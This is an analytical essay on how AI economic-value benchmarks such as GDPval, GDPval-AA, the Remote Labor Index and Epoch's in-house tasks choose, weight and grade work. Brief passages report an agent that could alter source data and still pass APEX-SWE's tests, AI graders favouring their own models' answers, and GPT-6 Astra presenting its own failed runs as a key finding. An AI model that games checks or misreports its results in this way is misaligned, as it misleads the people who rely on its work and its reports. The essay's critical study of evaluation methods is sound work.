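Management, legal work and engineering are underrepresented whether occupations are weighted by jobs or by total wages, and more so by wages. The choice of weighting matters most when comparing well-paid and badly paid work. Management has 1.4 times as many jobs as healthcare support, which includes home health aides and nursing assistants, but five times the total wages. An AI system that did well at management and badly at healthcare support would get a much better overall score if evaluators weighted by wages rather than jobs.

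Weighting by hours makes less difference between broad groups. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, people in management, business and finance worked an average of 41.2 hours a week, and people in service occupations worked 34.5. Counting hours instead of people raises the share of management, business and finance from 19.1% to 20.5% and lowers the share of service work from 16.6% to 15.0%. Hours could matter much more within an occupation, as they did in the earlier coding example, but averages for whole occupations cannot show this.

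The group makes up 19.1% of workers in a household survey but about 14% of jobs in the employer survey used for the table, partly because the employer survey leaves out the self-employed.

Weighting by jobs is reasonable for estimating how many workers AI might affect, and weighting by wages for estimating what employers might save. *JobBench* (2026) rejects economic weights and selects the workflows that experts most want to delegate, on the grounds that tests built around economic value treat AI as a replacement for workers. A tedious task could matter a great deal by that standard even if employers pay little for it.

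Counting every benchmark task equally isn't neutral either, because it gives the most weight to whatever builders found easiest to collect. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) observes that designers usually choose weights arbitrarily, and proposes calculating them from how similar the tasks are, so that near-copies don't dominate the score. This would help when a benchmark contains nine versions of the same exam. But if clerks file thousands of nearly identical forms, an evaluator measuring the success rate over a year's office work should count them all.

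### The case for testing so much programming

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew mostly to convenience, and grant that it has helped research advance quickly. Programming tasks are easy to state in words, and a computer can test the finished code, so developers can try an agent thousands of times without paying an expert to read the results. Judging a business strategy or a legal argument takes much longer, and competent judges may disagree.

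Automatic tests can still measure less than they appear to. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found that in 13 of them an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent has to upload a table of users. Six tests check, for example, that the script runs and that the uploaded file isn't empty, but none compares the rows with the original.

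Choosing tasks because they are easy to check could also cause selection bias. Developers can train models more easily on these tasks, so models may do better on them than on the rest of the same job. Deliberately making a benchmark's programming tasks hard would instead lower scores, and the audit's figures can't show which effect is larger.

Another defence is that coding ability may carry over to other work. Wang and colleagues accept that agents can use software to do many kinds of job, but object that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other fields. In the recorded runs they analysed, agents did best on self-contained work and struggled to find information or coordinate with people, which gives some reason to doubt that coding ability carries over evenly.

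Even if programming skill carries over to other work, that would be a better argument for training on programming than for testing on it. If models with higher coding scores always did better at management too, a coding test could rank models by management ability. But a model that succeeds on 90% of coding tasks might succeed on 80% of management tasks or on 30%, and an evaluator would have to test it on management tasks to find out.

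## GDPval: tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Its builders started with statistics on the US economy and worked down to individual tasks, instead of starting with tasks that are easy to collect or check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and a public subset of 220, five for each occupation. The paper's main results come from the public subset.

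Each task requires a finished piece of work, and about two thirds of tasks come with reference files. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard that uses the public tasks, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band of five musicians. The plan must show where the musicians, microphones and loudspeakers go, and number every input and output.

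### From economic statistics to occupations

GDPval covers every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These nine sectors range from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together produce about 76% of GDP. Construction and the other smaller sectors are excluded.

GDPval then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. From each sector it took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages (number of workers multiplied by average pay). A large occupation can therefore qualify without high pay, as customer service representatives did. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

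GDPval used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label every task that O*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. GDPval then weighted each task by O*NET's ratings of its relevance, importance and frequency, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if its digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight. For example, if an occupation has four tasks with weights of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, and only the first two are digital, its digital share is 65% and it qualifies. But GDPval contains only computer work, so it doesn't test the other 35% of the job. Registered nurses are among the 44 occupations, but a high score on their tasks wouldn't show how well an AI system could change a dressing.

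This part of the design is clear enough for others to repeat, and it brings in work that other benchmarks neglect. But every occupation gets the same number of tasks, 2.3% of the test, so the test isn't proportional to the economy. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year, about 16% of the roughly $3 trillion that goes to all 44 occupations, while concierges earn $1.8 billion, or 0.06%.

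Wage weights could correct that imbalance but couldn't represent the occupations that the rules excluded. In professional services, workers in the fifth occupation on the list earn $109 billion in total. The sixth occupation has no tasks, while concierges have 30. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that they didn't have the budget to cover every industry and occupation, so they began with the largest.

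### How professionals wrote the tasks

OpenAI recruited the task writers through LinkedIn and by approaching people directly. Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of promotion, recognition and management. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those accepted averaged 14 years' experience. Each occupation had at least five qualified professionals, most of them in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

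OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes deliberately recruiting a range of experts, such as lawyers from different practice areas and from firms of different sizes. That should help GDPval cover more of the work within an occupation. But people with a record of promotion are not typical workers, and a lawyer with 14 years' experience probably handles different matters from a new associate. GDPval may therefore contain too little junior work. The same experts also produced the work that models have to match, so the human standard is probably higher than the average professional's.

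The writers based their tasks on work they had done, then matched each one to O*NET's list of tasks for their occupation. OpenAI told them not to submit personal or confidential material, and when reviewers found some, the writers replaced it with realistic fictional material. In effect, the sampling frame was whatever work the writers remembered, thought suitable and could share. This makes it impossible to count the work left out, which an evaluator could do when drawing tickets from an accounting firm's log.

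Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard. OpenAI's models also screened each submission and flagged any that seemed too simple, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work, though the writers could overrule the models.

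This screen can exclude most of a worker's tasks. Suppose an office worker spends four hours on a report and the other four answering 48 five-minute requests. The short requests are 98% of the day's tasks but only half of its hours. Removing them would leave a sample that represents the day's hours poorly and its tasks even worse. In GDPval's public subset, the shortest task takes half an hour and the median task takes five hours.

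Screening out simple tasks probably lowers scores, because models did best on the shortest tasks that remained. Checking that a colleague could complete each task from the supplied material probably raises scores, because it removes work that depends on knowing the client or the firm. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

Neither check depends directly on whether a model succeeds, so GDPval's selection is milder than adversarial filtering. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares GDPval with APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law. The builders of APEX-Agents used language models to make their tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

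### Why this is a purposive sample

GDPval is a purposive sample, like more than half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. An occupation enters if it meets the rules, and a task enters if a professional thinks of it and reviewers approve it. None of these steps draws a task at random, so nobody knows the inclusion probability of an ordinary tax return or nursing plan. Without those probabilities, an evaluator can't use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator to estimate a success rate for the occupation's work from GDPval scores.

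A purposive sample can still have little selection bias if the people who choose the tasks have no reason to care how models do on them. This was largely true of GDPval's task writers, since their pay didn't depend on the models' results. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the best model in its first results was Claude Opus 4.1, from its competitor Anthropic. A company choosing tasks to promote its own model probably wouldn't have published that result.

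As evidence that GDPval is representative, Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts from each occupation rated how representative each task was on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.43 for the full set and 4.50 for the public subset. But high ratings for individual tasks don't make the set representative. If all 30 accounting tasks were ordinary tax returns, accountants could reasonably give each a 5, and the test would still omit audits. The review process should also produce a high average, because OpenAI drew most of its reviewers from the people who wrote the tasks, and reviewers sent tasks back for revision partly to make them more representative.

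Comparing GDPval's tasks with O*NET is a less subjective way to check their coverage. The public subset covers 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (14%) and 26 of the 41 general work activities (63%). The activity figure is close to the one in Wang and colleagues' audit. Coverage of activities is much higher because they are broad categories, while O*NET tasks are specific duties.

Coverage is low partly because the public subset of GDPval has only 220 tasks. If each involved just one O*NET task, with no overlap, coverage would reach only 15%. Most involve several, so there must be a good deal of overlap. On average, the public subset covers about five O*NET tasks per occupation. It could include the intended five GDPval tasks for pharmacists and still miss most of what a pharmacist does at a computer.

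### How graders compare a model with a professional

GDPval compares a model's work with that of the professional who wrote the task. A grader from the same occupation sees the request and the reference files, and ranks the unlabelled pieces of work. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

For the 2025 results, each model attempted every public task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task. The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work, which is recognisable for some models. xAI's Grok 4 also occasionally referred to itself by name.

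Graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues score agreement as 1 if two graders give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. Average agreement was 71%. Two graders picking winners at random would average 50%, so a single verdict is noisy and averaging nine per task is worthwhile.

A model can lose such a comparison and still produce usable work. OpenAI asked other experts to review the cases that its GPT-5 model had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts preferred the model's work, and in the remaining half or so they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. The win-or-tie rate measures how often a model at least matches a strong professional. It could be zero even if all the model's work were usable, so it differs from the success rate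 s(t) that an employer would want to average over a year's work.

The reverse can also happen, because the analysis assumes that the human's work is good enough. If the human's report is poor, a model can tie with it by producing an equally poor report.

### Results from 2025 to 2026

In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, from April 2026, the best model matches or beats the professional in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, up from 47.6% for the best model seven months earlier.

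| Date of result | Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The February figure comes from Brand and Burnham, who split it into 60% wins and 14% ties. Another version of the same model, GPT-5.2 at the "xhigh" setting, had 50% wins and 21% ties. A reader who sees only the combined rates, which differ by three points, could think the two versions almost equal, although their win rates differ by ten points.

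Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. With 220 tasks, a score near 85% has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells as a stronger version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, lower than the standard version. The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

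It may still overstate how much models improved at office work in general. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write now that the events have happened. Training could matter more, since OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and it did. If developers have since trained their models on similar tasks, GDPval scores could have risen faster than performance on the work that the task writers left out. The grading protocol may also have changed. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI hasn't stated how many people grade each comparison in its later results.

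No human-graded results seem to have appeared since April. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) replaces the win-or-tie rate with a rating by Artificial Analysis. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that GDPval was missing from GPT-6 Astra's September launch, even though OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by performance at economically valuable work.

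A company may have innocent reasons for not publishing a benchmark score. Human grading is expensive, and a test on which several models score above 80% is less useful for telling them apart. But a company that decides after testing which benchmarks to publish can also leave out a disappointing score.

### GDPval-AA ranks models against each other

The rating in OpenAI's July table comes from GDPval-AA, which uses GDPval's public tasks but measures something different. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts the 220 tasks once, and a panel of AI judges compares the results of different models in pairs. These comparisons produce an *Elo rating*, a scale first used for chess players. Under the usual formula, the share of comparisons that model A should win against model B, with a tie counting as half a win, is

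expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400)).

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1856. The formula predicts that Opus would win about 51% of its comparisons with Kimi. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

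Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score at 1600. Opus should win about 82% of comparisons with it. That win rate doesn't measure how often either model's work would satisfy a client. If every model improved by the same amount, the gaps between their scores would stay the same.

An earlier version, GDPval-AA v2, allows a comparison of the two methods. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, it set the rating of human experts' work at roughly 1000. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.5 is rated 1494 on that version and Gemini 3.1 Pro 962. The formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would win about 94% of comparisons with a human and Gemini about 45%. OpenAI's win-or-tie rates for the same models were 84.9% and 67.3%.

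Ties can't explain this difference. Counting a tie as half a win would lower both of OpenAI's rates, which would bring Gemini closer to its predicted share but move GPT-5.5 further away. The judges and the software the models worked in also differed, and the published figures don't separate their effects. Whatever the cause, an Elo rating can't extend the series of win-or-tie rates past April 2026. Even with the same tasks, the choice of judge and set-up can apparently change a model's result by 20 points.

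### What the capability profile shows

GDPval was meant to show which kinds of work models do well, and Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) report results by sector and occupation. The strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Results varied even more by occupation.

The largest differences were between file types. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* gives the win rates from the paper's chart. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text tasks, 46% on PDF files, 45% on Excel spreadsheets and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets.

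Models learn mainly from text, so it would be surprising if they really were worst at writing it. The Decoder says the format probably influences human reviewers. An OpenAI experiment gives this some support. OpenAI told GPT-5 to check the layout of its files before submitting them and picked the best of four attempts. The new instructions removed black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by about 5 points. But Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the text tasks come from different occupations and involve different work. There are too few tasks to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the job. The psychologists had the same difficulty when their selected and random questions differed in more than one respect.

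Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. This is consistent with longer tasks being harder, though the mix of occupations may also differ between short and long tasks. A set with the same occupations but more short tasks would probably have given the 2025 models a higher overall score.

### How finely five tasks can resolve an occupation

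The profile by occupation has a problem that doesn't depend on interpretation. Each occupation has five public tasks. If each task ends in a plain success or failure, and the true success rate is p, the margin of error for n randomly drawn tasks is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

| Tasks | What they cover | Margin at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One occupation, public subset | ±44 points |
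| 25 | One sector of five occupations, public subset | ±20 points |
| 30 | One occupation, full set | ±18 points |
| 220 | Whole public subset | ±7 points |

A margin of 44 points covers almost the whole range from complete failure to complete success. If a model's true rate were 50% in all 44 occupations, about eight occupations would still show a rate of 80% or more by chance, and about eight would show 20% or less. Someone could easily write a convincing article about why AI is better at some of these jobs than others, even though the differences arose by chance.

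The nine comparisons per task help a little, because they allow a task's score to fall between 0 and 1. Based on the 71% agreement between graders and ignoring ties, the margin for five tasks, roughly calculated, is closer to ±30 points. More grading of the same five tasks can't reduce it much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks were sampled.

All these margins also assume a random draw, so they leave out any error from the way the writers and reviewers chose the tasks.

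### The cost of human grading

Grading one model on 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task, takes 1,980 comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average, so this is about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI paid its experts at least $40 an hour, so the grading costs at least $79,000 per model. Graders sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work at once, so testing several models together may have saved some time. Grading the full set of tasks in the same way would take 11,880 comparisons and cost at least $475,000 per model.

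Evaluators might be able to improve the profile without more grading by spreading the same 1,980 comparisons over all 1,320 tasks, with one or two for each. The estimate for a single task would be much noisier, but each occupation would have 30 tasks instead of five. By the same rough calculation as before, the margin for an occupation would fall from about ±30 points to about ±16. OpenAI instead made more comparisons per task on fewer tasks, which makes more sense for checking how well people agree about a deliverable than for comparing lawyers with pharmacists.

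OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which costs far less than human graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, only 5 points less often than they agreed with each other. But it agreed less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. A grader whose errors depend on which model did the work can distort a comparison even when the tasks are perfectly representative. OpenAI published the grader but still recommended using human experts.

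### Clear requests and missing context

GDPval's tasks also differ from ordinary work because the request contains everything needed and the model submits its work once, without asking questions or revising a draft. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as the experts would expect in practice. Yet OpenAI concedes that in real jobs, finding out what the task is often takes effort. A lawyer, for example, may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right document to write.

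OpenAI tested how much this matters by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human graders found that GPT-5 did worse on them and struggled particularly to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public subset, so its win rates are not comparable with the main results.

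Some of the decline may come from an unfair comparison, because the human work in GDPval was done by the person who wrote the task, who knew what the short request left out. A fairer experiment would compare the model with another professional given the same short request. The result still shows that the wording of tasks is part of what defines a population. "Legal work with a complete brief" and "legal work as clients ask for it" are different populations, and a model can have a different success rate on each even if the underlying cases are the same.

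Brand and Burnham's broader criticism is that GDPval supplies only the files a task needs, whereas an employee usually has to find them among many others while keeping in mind the firm's policies and several unfinished jobs. They think progress on GDPval will correlate with real usefulness, but even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could take over a profession. They expect workers would instead spend more of their time delegating tasks and checking results. They also report that the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, was 4%.

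OpenAI acknowledges much of this in its own list of limits. GDPval excludes physical work, communication between people, and tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. These exclusions are reasonable for a first version, but they limit the population to well-specified, self-contained computer work in 44 occupations, which is much narrower than the economic statistics at the start of the selection might suggest.

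How much the difference matters depends on what someone does with the score. OpenAI announced that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure ignores the time people spend checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the expected time if a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough:

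expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H.

Here M is the model's time, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5, R is the 109 minutes of review, H is the 404 minutes the professional needs alone, and w is the model's win rate. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the total is about 360 minutes, so the professional works about 1.12 times as fast as they would alone. If the win rate on ordinary, less tidy work were 20 points lower, the total would be 441 minutes, and trying the model first would take longer than working alone. With the 84.9% win rate that GPT-5.5 reached in April 2026 and the same M, R and H, the total falls to about 175 minutes. A win rate 20 points lower would raise that to 255 minutes, which is still less than the professional needs alone.

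## Freelance projects and one institute's own work

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks worked from memory and filled gaps with realistic fiction. Other evaluators have collected jobs that clients commissioned or that an employer's staff do regularly. This removes much of the doubt about whether a brief is realistic, but someone still has to choose which jobs to include. The best scores on such tests have ranged from 2.5% in 2025 to 65% in 2026, and only part of that difference comes from better models.

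### How the Remote Labor Index collected its projects

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They ruled out about a third and advertised for freelancers in the rest. The 358 people they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site. These freelancers were willing to sell samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, which produced 550 projects. A little over 200 passed the team's checks, and another 33 came from digital work the team found elsewhere online.

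Each project contains a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client supplies pictures of earbuds and wants a 3D model and five short animations of their features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Across all projects, the reported times have a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. The mean is much higher because a few projects took hundreds of hours.

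To check these times, Mazeika and colleagues drew 60 Upwork freelancers at random and looked at 275 jobs they had completed. The average length was about the same, which is good evidence that the projects are not unusually long. The evidence on the mix of work is weaker because they compared the index with Upwork's list of category names, which, like Wang and colleagues' coverage measure, does not account for how many jobs each category holds. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the jobs themselves lean more towards software than the list does.

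The freelancers also decided which past jobs to offer, and they probably chose work they were proud of. The team dropped any project in which the human's work would not have satisfied a reasonable client, so the index never compares an AI system with the poor work that real freelancers sometimes deliver.

### Why most of the projects are multimedia

Evaluators examine each piece of work in a web viewer that shows documents, images, video and 3D models, and plays sound. The team therefore left out work that the viewer could not display, such as desktop applications. The team also left out search engine optimisation, because nobody can tell immediately whether it has worked, and jobs that depend on talking to a client, such as tutoring. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories, with video, computer-aided design, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture among the largest.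 Brand and Burnham attribute the large share of multimedia work mainly to the rule that evaluators must be able to judge the output by eye or ear.

Another rule had a similar effect and is harder to defend. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". This is adversarial filtering applied to whole categories rather than to individual projects that a model had solved, and it gives Upwork writing jobs an inclusion probability of zero.

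Excluding a type of work can change the result a great deal when the score on the remaining jobs is low. Suppose writing makes up 20% of freelance jobs, and a model succeeds on 60% of the writing and 3% of everything else. Its overall success rate is 14.4%, but a test without writing would give 3%. The exclusion makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but less sense for an estimate of how much remote work AI can do, which is how Mazeika and colleagues present the result.

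### What counts as success

The index's main measure is the *automation rate*, the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. In October 2025, an agent from the company Manus had the best score, 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. The tested systems' few successes included sound effects for a video game, advertising images and an interactive chart.

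The projects Manus completed successfully were also cheaper than average. Human freelancers had earned $1,720 for them, out of $143,991 for the whole set. Weighting projects by price instead of counting them equally would cut the score from 2.5% to 1.2%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team's own checks are more convincing. The team re-examined every success, and two members re-judged the work on 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. Still, finding none in a sample of 50 shows only that such mistakes affect fewer than about 6% of cases, so the true success rate could still be well above 2.5%.

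### Under-elicitation

A low score can also come from *under-elicitation*, which means testing a model in conditions that stop it from showing what it can do. Brand and Burnham suspected that this affected the first runs. In the two set-ups the team provided, models had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and little of the relevant software was preinstalled. One set-up used Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop and other common programs, so models had to use less capable substitutes. The other steered models towards a separate video generator, so a model's score depended partly on that generator's faults.

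Some of the failures fit this suspicion. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the AI work and missing parts in 35.7%, and a person with little time and an unfamiliar computer might also hand in something unfinished. But 45.6% of the work was of poor quality, which more time would not necessarily have fixed. Manus ran as a finished commercial product, outside the team's two set-ups, and still completed only six projects.

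The team later installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. According to Brand and Burnham, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with these improvements. The best score was still about 4% in February 2026. The poor conditions may have hidden some ability, but removing the most obvious obstacles did not raise scores much.

The next change was much larger. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

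| Reported | Best system | Automation rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Manus's own product; one-hour limit in the team's set-ups |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Claude Cowork software |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications |

For the July results, each model also had a powerful graphics processor when it needed one. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the model revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improved results. The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore reflects both a better model and better conditions, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. Running Opus 4.6 again under the July conditions would help separate the two effects.

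The July scores are easier to compare with one another. Under nearly the same conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, a difference of five projects. Fable 5's lead is much larger, but it had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. The Center set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more to run and most projects were meant to finish within budget.

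No set of test conditions is neutral, because employers would use AI in different ways. One deciding whether to use AI today would want to know how it does with good software and plenty of time, but one who plans to type a request into a chatbot should expect less than 15.8%. Fable 5 has had two successors since July, so the best current models can probably do better.

Early reports gave a slightly different figure. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5 at 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reported that US export controls had interrupted the run after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The missing projects mattered little here, but reporting that lower limit is a good habit, because an evaluator could otherwise inflate a score by stopping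 a run before the hardest tasks.

### Cheaper judges and longer projects

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

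An AI judge can miss the faults that cause human clients to reject work. In one project, the client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and did not match the picture. A judge has to open the model in design software to notice this, and current agents are often bad at using such software.

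In the July results, the Center found that success did not fall as human hours rose, and it may even have increased slightly. Brand and Burnham had expected the index to be hard partly because its projects take people so long. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled person but too hard for a model, while a model can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. On GDPval, by contrast, the 2025 models did worse on longer tasks. No model had more than 38 successes on the index, too few to detect a weak trend, but the results don't suggest that the 29-hour average alone explains the low scores.

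### A benchmark from a marketplace's own records

At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Terzolo, Yi and colleagues presented *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, which started from a marketplace's records instead of asking freelancers to pick samples. They kept only jobs in which the client had agreed to a fixed price for a single delivery and had accepted the work. An AI agent then assessed whether each job was feasible, and people checked a subset by hand. The benchmark covers nine categories and 572 types of task, with average payments of $35 to $250 per job.

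Records are a better sampling frame than freelancers' choices. An evaluator with the full list of jobs could draw at random within each category, calculate the inclusion probabilities, and repeat the draw every year as demand changes. Terzolo and colleagues did not follow this full procedure, but they point out that new jobs can refresh the benchmark.

Their filters still remove a lot of work. They exclude all hourly jobs, and the single-milestone jobs that remain are likely to be simpler than projects that a client pays for in stages. The feasibility check could also introduce selection bias. Scores will be too high if the agent tends to approve jobs that an AI system can do, but the effect should be much smaller if it only removes jobs with missing files.

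Terzolo and colleagues report first results for several models on writing jobs only, which Mazeika and colleagues excluded. Both teams describe their tasks as real freelance work, but hardly any job could appear in both tests, so a high score on one would not conflict with a low score on the other. In some of the writing experiments, people also gave feedback and the AI revised its work, as often happens with a human freelancer, whereas on the Remote Labor Index the model gets a written brief and can't ask the client anything. Brand and Burnham consider this setup less unrealistic for freelance projects than for office work, since a freelancer usually starts with little knowledge of the client's business.

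### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI

An employee's task often relies on colleagues' knowledge of what the organisation wants, whereas a freelance brief has to make sense to a stranger. Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Burnham's review, tested models on its own work in October 2026 and called the results the Epoch Automation Reports.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models attempted each task once, without human help. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Staff graded the work by hand against a *rubric*, a list of requirements they would also apply to a colleague's work.

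Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. Epoch would need 100% before handing over a task, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If a person had submitted any of the 11 pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision, so the score would be close to zero under the all-or-nothing standard of the Remote Labor Index.

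A model can score 65% on a rubric and still produce almost no acceptable work. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance per requirement rises to 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why rubric scores can rise for a long time before a model produces work an employer would accept, and why such work may then become common quite suddenly.

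The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models with downloadable weights struggled even on the clearly defined tasks.

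Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% of requirements met may consist largely of the easier items. A model might propose promising research directions but fail to turn them into a workable experiment. If the proposals take an hour and the experiment takes a week, meeting 65% of the requirements saves much less than 65% of the time.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested, including these two newer ones, met the standard for employees.

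### What one small employer can represent

Epoch chose tasks that its staff do regularly, which makes the set a purposive sample. With only 11 tasks, the average score would be imprecise even if Epoch had drawn them at random. If scores on single tasks typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin of error is about 13 points.

Epoch also removed one task because models had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the published average covers the 11 remaining tasks, restoring the chart task with a score of 100% would raise the average only from 65% to about 68%. But the share of tasks that AI can take over would go from none in 11 to one in 12. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, its average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more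 of the work. Using a fixed set of tasks, or reporting the number of removed tasks beside each new score, would avoid this problem.

For Epoch's own decisions, the test has advantages over a larger benchmark. The graders know what good work looks like there, the models get realistic background information, and a pass leads directly to a change in how the staff work. The test has the same limit as Brunswik's study of a single student. A research group that studies AI does unusual work, so its results are weak evidence about an insurance office, or even about another research group with different standards for a good chart.

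Epoch could also use Brunswik's method by recording what its staff are doing at random moments. This would give it a sample of its working hours, including meetings, emails and other work that people may not think of as a task. Comparing samples from several employers would show how much the results depend on the employer.

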